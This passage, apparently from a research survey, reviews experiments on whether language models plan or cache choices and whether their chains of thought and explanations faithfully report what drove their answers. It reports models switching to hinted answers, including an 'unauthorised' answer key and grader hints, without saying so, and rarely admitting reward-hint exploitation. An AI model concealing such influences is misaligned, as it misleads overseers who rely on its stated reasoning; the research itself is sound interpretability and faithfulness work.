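Knowing how developers trained an artificial system does not settle whether its choices are planned or cached. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang and colleagues (2016) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, a kind of neural network that carries information forward from one step to the next, on many episodes of tasks that included a version of the two-step task. They then stopped adjusting the network and let it play new episodes, so that any further learning had to happen in its activations. Its choices followed the model-based pattern, as though it had a map of the task, even though the training rule contained none.

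Developers train language models partly by rewarding good answers, but this doesn't imply that the finished model picks its answers by stored value.

The model-based pattern also doesn't prove that a system works out consequences. A system could store two rules, "if B has just given a reward, choose Right" and "if A has just given a reward, choose Left". It would then switch options after a rare route led to a reward, without working out at the time where each option leads. To distinguish this from planning, an experimenter has to make a change that the stored rules don't cover, such as swapping where the two options usually lead and telling the system about the swap.

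### Two-step results in language models

The language models in these tests learned *in context*, from earlier choices and results listed in the prompt, with no change to their internal settings. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the task as a story about spaceships, planets and aliens who hand over treasure or junk. In 200 runs of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice if a rare route had led to treasure, and more likely if it had led to junk. This is the model-based pattern, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 was planning.

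The story may have made planning easier. It described each ship by the planet it usually reached, which gave GPT-3 much of the information about routes that the volunteers in Lisbon and New York had to discover for themselves. GPT-3 also gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions of a standard test of reflective thinking, and failed a task that required it to use a causal structure stated in the prompt. Binz and Schulz found that small changes of wording elsewhere in their experiments could completely change its answers.

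*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) ran the two-step task on 35 language models as part of a larger set of psychology experiments. It scaled each model's score so that random choice counted as 0 and the average person as 1. The commercial models that could do the task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was much more model-based than people. Across all 35 models, those with more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) were more model-based. The amount of training data made no significant difference.

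The same team tried two prompts on five of the models. Telling the model to break the problem into smaller steps and reason through each raised the model-based score by about 65% on average. Telling it to state the relevant concepts and principles first and then reason from them raised the score by about 119%. Some of the planning may therefore take place in the written reasoning, where a reader can inspect it. The section "How often do stated reasons leave out what changed the answer?" covers whether that text includes everything that affected the answer.

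Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked inside a model as it chose. They gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, a simplified two-step task in which every action had a fixed result. Its choices fitted *Q-learning*, a model-free method that extends the simple update rule to sequences of actions. The prediction error becomes

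δ = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action taken)

where γ sets how much future rewards count. This lets an early action gain value by leading to a good position, before any reward arrives. Q-learning explained Llama's choices better than a version that ignored future rewards, and far better than a rule of repeating whatever it had done most often.

The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components, to look for a component that tracked the prediction error. The best match, in the 34th of the model's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. When they switched that component off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the layer's weakest-matching component did not make its choices less like Q-learning. These tests give better evidence about the mechanism than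 choices alone.

But Demircan and colleagues did not report fitting a model-based planner. Their task also lacked the rare routes that distinguish planning from Q-learning in the original task. Without those routes, both methods lead to the same actions once a chooser has learned the task. The experiment shows that something like a prediction error influences Llama's choices, but not how much Llama plans.

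Another experiment by the team points to a method between planning and caching. Llama read a sequence of 401 steps through a network of linked names, with no rewards, and had to predict the next name. Components of its activations tracked the *successor representation*, a stored estimate of how often each position is likely to come up after the current one. Multiplying those estimates by the current reward at each position gives a value without simulating the route. A chooser using this method would adapt at once to a change in rewards but not to a change in routes, so it would pass a devaluation test and fail a transition revaluation test. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a given model's choices are planned or cached.

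These results are historical, since all the models are several generations old. More recently, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examined how Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, performs on the two-step task. It lists what any agent needs for the task: gradual learning from feedback, a way to evaluate first choices using the map, and a memory that lasts from the first decision to the outcome. Matching people's choices is weaker evidence than showing that a model has those parts.

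*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) had people and models sample from up to four buttons and draw conclusions from the results. The best reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions but were consistently worse at deciding what to sample. The study inferred strategies from choices rather than from the models' written reasoning.

### Knowledge that is present but does not drive the choice

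A cached choice can go wrong because the chooser never consults a map. A language model can also choose badly even when its activations contain the information for a better choice. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied this in three open models, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen2.5. In one task, the model had to cross a grid of 25 cells to reach a goal. It could see only the neighbouring cells but kept a record of those it had already seen. The models often moved back and forth between the same places. The smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, did this in 81% of its attempts and reached the goal in 13%.

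The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts a fact from a model's activations, to estimate how good each possible move was. They scored each move by the length of the shortest remaining path, using the part of the map seen so far and treating unseen cells as open. The probe's input was the activations from just before the model wrote its move. The other task was a simulated online shop. For each product link, the researchers had the model continue 40 times after clicking it, and scored the link by how good the resulting purchases were. They then trained a probe to pick the better of two links.

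| | Model chose worse action, probe picked better one | Model chose better action, probe picked worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3% of positions | 0.1–1.8% |
| Online shop | 39.8–43.9% of positions | 8.3–12.7% |

The ranges cover the three models. In the grid, the probe identified the best move in at least 95% of the positions where the model chose a wrong move. Luo and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*.

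A probe can sometimes succeed by doing part of the work itself. The researchers could also read the grid's layout from the activations, so a probe trained on correct distances might convert that layout into a ranking of moves that the model never formed. Two facts make this less likely, though neither rules it out. The probe is linear, which limits how much it can compute, and it ranked moves correctly even where a known obstacle forced a detour and heading towards the goal would have failed.

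Pushing activations in the direction that the probe read had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. The researchers then learned a different set of changes, based on how activations naturally differ when one action is better than another. These changes shifted choices more reliably, especially in later layers. Steering the larger Qwen model this way, with the probe as a guide, raised its average score in the online shop from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. The model may therefore act on the information in a different form from the one the probe reads.

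In other cases the unused knowledge appears in the answer itself. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (Pratyush Singh, 2026) gave two OpenAI models economics problems about rival firms that choose where to locate and what to charge. Three of the problems asked the model to infer hidden facts from market results. Each model answered each of these three problems nine times, for 27 answers per model, and another language model judged separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle. GPT-4.1-mini identified the right principle in 29.6% of its answers and applied it in none. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before answering, identified it in 37.0% and applied it in 18.5%.

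One prompt required the model to state the principles, then make predictions, then decide. With this prompt, GPT-5-mini named the principle in 25.9% of answers (7 of 27) and carried it out in the same percentage. Singh concludes that the gap had closed, but equal totals don't establish that, and the results still list a gap of 14.8%, or 4 answers. This could happen if four answers named the principle without carrying it out and four others carried it out without naming it. The second group would be more interesting for self-report, as a small example of a model applying a principle it didn't describe.

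Singh's result is weaker evidence of unused knowledge than the grid experiment. Applying an economic principle can take several steps of calculation, so a model may state the principle correctly and then get the math wrong. Singh accepts that explanation for GPT-4.1-mini. Even so, the result is a reason to be careful with explanations that cite a sound principle, because a model can state the right principle in an answer that doesn't follow it.

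### Where the comparison with self-report is an analogy

None of these experiments shows that language models explain planned choices better than cached ones. Binz and Schulz, Coda-Forno and colleagues, and Demircan and colleagues all identified strategies from the models' choices or activations, but did not compare those strategies with the models' own explanations. Applying the distinction to self-report relies on an analogy with people, and even in people, researchers dispute the link between planning a choice and being able to report what drove it.

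The analogy is weakest for learning within a conversation. A person who has played 300 rounds remembers some of them imperfectly, but a language model explaining its last choice still has every round in its input, as long as the text fits. It could describe a cached choice correctly just by rereading those rounds, so a correct description would not show privileged access.

Tendencies that a model acquired in training more closely resemble cached choices. Rewards may have shaped a choice without leaving any record in the conversation, much as a stored value keeps no record of the trials behind it. Direct tests are needed to find out whether a model can describe such a tendency ("Can a model describe a rule that training taught it?"). A probe can find information that no explanation mentions, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model can report the information. Anthropic researchers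 have proposed that reportable concepts occupy a particular part of the activations, the J-space ("What inside a model decides whether its knowledge can be reported?").

A two-step task could test the analogy. Researchers would estimate from a model's choices how much weight it gives to planned and cached values, then ask for its reasons after rewards that came by a rare route. They could explain the task's structure in some runs but not others, as Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues did with people. They could also give a second model the same transcript to see whether it explains the choices equally well. Suppose a model chooses Left, finds a reward at B, then chooses Left again and explains that Left is the best way back to B. If its other answers in that run show that it knows Right usually leads to B, the explanation would describe a plan that the model did not make.

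## How often do stated reasons leave out what changed the answer?

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to add something to the prompt that influences its answer, then check whether the model mentions it. Nisbett and Wilson ran a similar test on people, using word pairs to influence which detergent they named. Most such experiments on language models examine chains of thought rather than explanations written after the answer.

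### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows a typical procedure. He first asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. He then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random. He keeps only the cases where the model changes its answer to the hinted option. In each of those, a judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The disclosure rate is

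(changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with a hint that a professor favours a certain option. The model switches to the professor's option on 50 questions and mentions the professor in its reasoning on 15 of those. The disclosure rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30%. The other 150 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint changed the answer.

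Models can also change their answers when nobody has added a hint. If asking again without the hint would have moved 5 of the 200 answers to the same wrong options, then about 5 of the 50 switches had nothing to do with the professor, and an accurate explanation of them would not mention him. If all 15 disclosures came from the other 45 switches, the disclosure rate would be 33% instead of 30%. Young set the temperature to zero to reduce this variation but could not guarantee that repeated runs would match exactly.

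### The early results

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using hard reasoning tasks. According to Young's summary, their biasing features included answers attributed to an authority and patterns in answer position. These features systematically swayed the models, but the chains of thought never mentioned them. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also failed to report the influence of position.

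Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added six kinds of hint to exam questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

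After further training that rewarded correct answers, models disclosed what had changed their answers slightly more often, but the gains then levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Disclosure in newer models

Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions, the hints changed 10,276 answers. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which each have 32 billion parameters, disclosed the hint 56.3% and 81.0% of the time.

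The kind of hint also mattered, and so did the way Young counted.

| What the hint claimed | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
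| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The table leaves out the sixth hint, which always put the target option first. It changed only 186 answers and added no text for a judge to look for.

The phrase search counted any chain of thought with a phrase such as "professor said", and a panel of three language models checked the rest. The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Almost every chain of thought that followed the professor seems to have mentioned him, but the judge found that only about half relied on his opinion. A model might mention the professor's view but argue for the same option on other grounds, without saying that his view decided its answer. That counts as disclosure if an explanation only has to mention what drove the answer, but not if it has to give it as a reason.

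This makes it hard to compare studies. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted more as acknowledgment, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. The higher rate is therefore poor evidence that models have become more candid. Comparisons within his study are safer, and they show that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged hints more often than the older DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B more often than the older QwQ-32B.

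Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to an expert or to their own past answers, although Young had expected them to omit the metadata and grader hints most often. He suggests that admitting deference may conflict with training in independent reasoning, while training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers (2025) found a sharper contrast in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may comment on a stolen answer key because it looks suspicious, without recognising that the key affected its answer. Models that often disclose suspicious hints may therefore not disclose ordinary influences as often.

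### What reaches the visible answer

Users often see only the final answer, while the chain of thought stays in a separate channel. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same experiment. In each case, a model had chosen the hinted wrong option. Young searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
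|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was an extreme case. Hint-related words appeared in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. Across models, these words appeared in both the chain of thought and the answer most often with the professor hint, in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, they appeared only in the chain of thought in 72.2% of cases.

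If the chain of thought did discuss the hint, lack of access can't explain why the answer left it out, because the model's reasoning was in its context when it wrote the answer. Some omissions may reflect brevity rather than concealment, since the prompt told the models to select one answer and did not ask them to justify it. The search may also have overcounted mentions of the hint in the chains of thought, because its list included common words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear for other reasons in thousands of words of reasoning.

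Reading a model's chain of thought still reveals much more than reading only its answer, as long as the chain of thought stays informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

### Answers settled before the reasoning begins

A chain of thought can also mislead by presenting an argument for an answer that the model had already reached. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a statement about sport was plausible.

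The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning started. Using 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and, separately, for those it went on to answer "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction in the activations, and they scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in that direction.

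The researchers used AUC to measure how well the scores predicted the final answers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 |

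Logic was also the task where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 65.4% of the logic questions right without a chain of thought and 89.6% with one. The models apparently worked out many of those answers as they wrote.

Even when a model's answer can be predicted before it reasons, the reasoning may still help determine that answer. To test this, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at least 80% of the answers stayed the same, so they did not need the written reasoning. Both exceptions involved sport, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B changed 32% of its answers and Gemma 2 9B changed 52%.

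When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with misleading reasoning, 52% to 78% of answers to the anachronism questions still changed, depending on the model. The early answers therefore seem to be defaults that later reasoning can change.

The team also pushed activations along the "yes" or "no" direction while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. In one case, a model that had correctly answered a question about Lionel Messi changed its answer and justified the new one by claiming he was a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion no longer followed from it.

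Such clean examples were in the minority. In a random sample of 200 changed answers, a judge found invented premises that supported the conclusion in 47 and true premises with an unsupported conclusion in 40. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them either, which suggests that the push often damaged the reasoning in general. The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote the answer itself, so they may have changed some answers directly without altering an earlier commitment. ("What inside a model decides whether its knowledge can be reported?" discusses what it takes to establish a mechanism.)

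None of these five models was trained as a reasoning model. When the team tried the method on GPT-OSS-20B, which was, the early activations predicted answers much less well except on anachronisms, and steering them changed few answers. The high rates of early commitment may therefore not apply to the reasoning models in Young's experiments.

### Naming a bias after the fact

Models sometimes criticise their own reasoning at length, but this may not be a sign of self-knowledge. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compared such criticism with performance. Three students had answered the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand, for extra credit in biology. The 17-year-old wrote formally about a concept with many interpretations, while the 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey. Lee asked six models to match the three answers to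 the writers' ages and genders and to state their confidence. In 603 sessions, she then revealed the correct matches and asked the model what had led to its choices.

The table shows accuracy and confidence when the models received no background about the texts. Random matching would be right a third of the time. The last column is the number of explanations that use a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", and it includes explanations from sessions where Lee had added some background.

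| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes far more than any other model, and in the passages Lee read, it did so to criticise its own reasoning. It was also the least accurate and the most confident. Lee concludes that the model that names the bias most fluently is also the most governed by it, and that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgment.

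GPT-4o did almost as badly as DeepSeek V4, so the ranking rests on a small difference. In 42 sessions without background, DeepSeek V4 assigned the 17-year-old's answer to an adult 38 times and GPT-4o did so 34 times. Although their error rates were similar, one model mentioned stereotypes in 68 explanations and the other in 2. How often a model mentions stereotypes seems to depend on something other than how much stereotypes affect it.

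DeepSeek V4's explanations may still be true. If it matched formal writing to an adult because of a stereotype, then an explanation that cites the stereotype is faithful. Lee's comparison shows that insightful criticism can come with poor judgment, not that the criticism is wrong. But the models gave their explanations after seeing the true ages, when anyone could have suggested stereotyping, so even a correct diagnosis would not show privileged access to their own reasoning. The models also could not have applied the lesson later, because every session started afresh.

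Lee's data also contain something close to a planted factor. When she described the texts as coming from "a community-college biology final", Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling them a written survey had no such effect. The college label changed some of the model's choices, but Lee did not count how many of its explanations mentioned the label.

Lee, who calls the work a case study, used three texts on one topic, counted words without checking each use, and had no human participants for comparison.

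### Artificial hints and stronger models

Few real prompts contain hints as conspicuous as a stolen answer key, so disclosure rates for planted hints may be a poor guide to everyday influences. Some researchers have looked for omissions without planting such conspicuous hints. According to Cox and colleagues, Arcuschin, Janiak and others (2025) used pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and found that models leaned systematically towards yes or no, then justified those leanings in their chains of thought. A model that answers "yes" to both questions must be wrong at least once.

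*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for unstated influences. A language model proposes factors that might affect decisions in a given task. The system then varies those factors in the input and checks which ones change the decisions without being given as a justification in the chain of thought. In a loan approval task, it found such a bias in Claude Sonnet 4. The system still intervenes on the input, but it varies factors that real loan applications might contain.

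Another objection is that better models stop changing their answers in response to hints, which leaves few changed answers to examine. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. Their prediction score, covered in "Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?", is meant to avoid the problem.

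The open-weight models that Young tested still followed hints, switching to the suggested answer in 20.2% to 44.6% of hinted runs, averaged over the six hints. Qwen3.5-27B switched the most, even though its accuracy without hints was 84.6%. OLMo-3-7B-Think had the lowest accuracy, 67.7%, but switched in 26.3% of runs. However, Young's hints were unusually explicit, and he did not test the leading proprietary models.

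The disclosure rate can also mislead when a model resists most hints. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) mainly uses a different measure, the unverbalised adoption rate. This is the share of all eligible cases with a cue, including those where the model ignored it, in which the answer follows the cue but the reasoning does not record a decision to do so. In the invented example, the model silently followed the professor on 35 of 200 questions, or 17.5%. Suppose a stronger model follows him on only 4 questions and discloses this once. Its disclosure rate is lower, at 25%, but its unverbalised adoption rate is only 1.5%. The disclosure rate is more useful for judging how candid a model is when a hint has worked, and the unverbalised adoption rate for judging how often a reader will miss an influence.

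### What silence about a hint can mean

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as proof of an unfaithful explanation. Any explanation in words must compress a computation spread across a large network, so it may omit a hint and still describe other parts of the process accurately. Their own tests confirmed that omissions are common. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it.

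They then had each model answer every question 128 times and looked only at the runs that followed the hint. If *n* runs followed it and *c* of those mentioned it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs mentions the hint is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. If 2 of 10 runs mention the hint, one run has a 20% chance of containing a mention, and a set of three has a 53% chance. With 16 runs and a hint from a professor, the average for Gemma 3 4B came close to 90%, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With hints hidden in tags or marked by black squares, extra runs made little difference.

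Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the models' explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. They acknowledge the concern that the measure picks out the few good explanations, but respond that luck alone should have produced a similar rise for every kind of hint. Still, a user normally reads one explanation, not the best of 16. Chen and colleagues also found that chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer, which counts against the idea that models left it out only for lack of space.

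Their other experiment tests more directly what the reasoning does. They selected chains of thought that did not mention the hint and measured the probability of the hinted answer under different combinations of question and reasoning. Suppose that probability is 10% when both the question and the reasoning come from a run without the hint. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the same reasoning raises it to 30%, the hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points. If leaving the hint out but using reasoning written with it raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points.

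In the real data for the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint therefore influenced the answer partly through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The hint in tags, which states the answer outright, generally had a larger direct effect, so the written reasoning mattered less.

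Their automatic judge was poor at spotting mentions of a hint, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated two of their other tests using only chains of thought with no hint-related words, and the findings held.

An explanation that leaves out the professor is still not fully faithful, because his opinion influenced the answer. If his opinion worked through the written argument, a careful reader could find the faulty step and reject the answer without knowing about the professor. But correcting the argument might not change the answer if his opinion influenced it some other way.

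## Can a model say how much weight it gave each attribute?

Experiments with planted hints test whether a model mentions one added influence. But most choices depend on several ordinary considerations at once, such as how well a drug works and how safe it is, and a full explanation would say how much each one counted. Researchers can check such an explanation by comparing the reported weights with weights estimated from many choices, as Morris and colleagues did with people choosing homes and films. The method suits language models because a researcher can collect thousands of choices from one model, each in a separate conversation.

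### From many choices to a set of weights

The usual tool is logistic regression, which fits the same kind of weighted sum as in the studies of homes and films. With *d* for the difference between options A and B on an attribute, positive when A has more of it, the formula is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of choosing A. The total on the right is zero when the options are equally likely and positive when A is more likely.

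The constant *b* measures any tendency to choose the option labelled A, whatever that option contains. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that every model it analysed favoured one label over the other. Researchers therefore show each pair in both orders or randomise the order. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) fitted weights for four values to models' clinical decisions. It randomised the order and left *b* out.

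Fitted weights have no natural unit. If a model chooses more consistently, all its weights grow in proportion, so only their relative sizes show which attributes influenced its choices more. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight of price gives the attribute's value in money. In the study of views, people's choices implied a value of about 22 Hong Kong dollars for each additional floor, and every model's choices implied much less.

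The weights can be used to explain a single choice. For example, a model might have to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. If the ratings are coded as −1, 0 and 1, a drug rated high on an attribute has an advantage of 2 over a drug rated low. Each attribute's contribution to the choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two drugs' ratings.

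| Attribute | Weight | Difference (A − B) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 0.9 | +2 | 1.8 |
| Safety | 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |
| Durability | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |

The contributions add up to 1.7. With *b* at zero, the probability of choosing A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.7)), or about 0.85. The model chooses A, then outputs "safety" when the researcher asks which attribute mattered most.

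Safety has the largest weight, but efficacy was the main driver of this choice because the drugs differ by two steps on efficacy and only one on safety. Without efficacy, the total would fall to −0.1 and the model would choose A about 48% of the time. Without safety, the total would be 0.5 and the model would still choose A about 62% of the time. Safety did influence the choice, but the model's answer would have better suited a question about which attribute generally counts most in its choices between drugs.

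### Random preferences in GPT-4o

In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and two colleagues trained random preferences into two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and asked the models how much weight they generally gave each attribute. The team used random preferences because ordinary ones are easy to guess. Most people like high ceilings, so a model's report that it favours them could be correct even if it were based only on what people usually like.

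The preferences belonged to 100 imaginary customers, each choosing between products of one type. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each product had five attributes, and the team gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The team then fine-tuned both models on 5,000 choices, 50 from each customer. The examples showed which option the customer picked but not the weights.

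To check what the models had learned, the team had them make 50 new choices for each customer and fitted weights to the results. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 in GPT-4o and 0.87 in GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the team showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. The team told them not to reveal which option they would choose, and averaged ten of these reports for each customer. The models couldn't work out their weights from their earlier choices, because none of those choices appeared in these conversations.

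The table shows how closely the reports matched the fitted weights. "Native" preferences are those that the team did not train in.

| Whose reports, and about what | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, about the trained-in preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on choices, about the same preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
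| Model trained on choices, about native preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the trained-in weights, so common sense can't explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Training on examples of choices had taught the models something they could express in numbers, even though they had not yet seen an example of a correct report.

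How much the models had learned is less clear. The team describes the reports as detailed and quantitative, but a report can correlate well with weights like these while containing very little information about their size. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a report that gives only the direction of each preference, as 100 or −100, will have a correlation of 0.87 with them. If 81% of the directions are right, the correlation will be about 0.54. The correlations alone therefore don't show that the models had learned much more than the direction of each preference.

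### Training on accurate reports

For the third row of the table, the team fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct answers to the question about weights. They trained the models on half of the customers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. A model could not have done well by memorising answers, since it had never seen a correct report for the customers in its test.

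This training used the random weights as the correct answers, although the fitted weights describe the models' choices more accurately. The two sets differ partly because the models had kept some of their ordinary preferences. Training on the fitted weights might have taught the models to shift their reports towards common sense, which would have improved their scores without improving their self-knowledge.

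The last two rows show whether the improvement extends to preferences the models already had. The team introduced 100 customers who had not appeared in the earlier training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. They fitted weights to 100 choices for each new customer and asked for reports as before. Training on reports about the original customers raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, so it also improved reports of weights that fine-tuning had not instilled.

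However, common sense could explain some of the accuracy here. A model may choose Jean Valjean's cereal by drawing on general beliefs about what such a man would like, then draw on the same beliefs again to report the weights. An outsider with those beliefs might have guessed the weights just as well, and the experiment did not include an outsider's guesses for comparison. (For other training methods, see "Can training make self-explanations more accurate?")

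The team notes that the trained models' scores are close to the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in people. The comparison is loose because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the model figures pool 500 attributes across 100 customers. The people had also received no training on correct answers.

The experiments leave open how the models produced their reports. As the team acknowledges, fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have had two separate effects, one on how the model chooses condos and another on how it describes the choosing. The description would then be accurate without drawing on the process that makes the choice. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they add that an outsider could estimate the weights by collecting enough of the model's choices, as the team itself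 did. The model's advantage is therefore over an observer who sees a single conversation. ("Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?" takes up stricter comparisons.)

### Learning to choose before learning to report

A model can learn a set of preferences well before it can describe them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to make choices like those in the examples, and the weights fitted to their choices eventually had a correlation of about 0.9 with the random weights.

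Their reports were much worse. Before fine-tuning, all but the smallest model described their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the reports. As training replaced the common-sense preferences with random ones, the reports stopped matching the choices, and only the 32-billion-parameter model's reports began to match again. For reasons the researchers don't know, the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to their choices.

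They then adjusted the training settings for the largest model and measured it at several points during training. After 1,000 steps, the correlation between its fitted weights and the random ones was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its fitted weights was only 0.25. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training still contained no examples of reports. If the researchers had stopped at 1,000 steps, they might have concluded that the model could barely describe its preferences.

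The figure of 0.83 shows what is possible rather than what is typical. The researchers tried 15 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average of choice accuracy and report accuracy, so they selected partly for the result they were studying. The delay isn't universal. In a smaller test on Google's Gemma 4 models, the 31-billion-parameter version learned to report accurately without a comparable delay. Atkinson and colleagues also found that it matters where in the network a model stores its preferences (see "What inside a model decides whether its knowledge can be reported?").

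### Naming the attribute that mattered most

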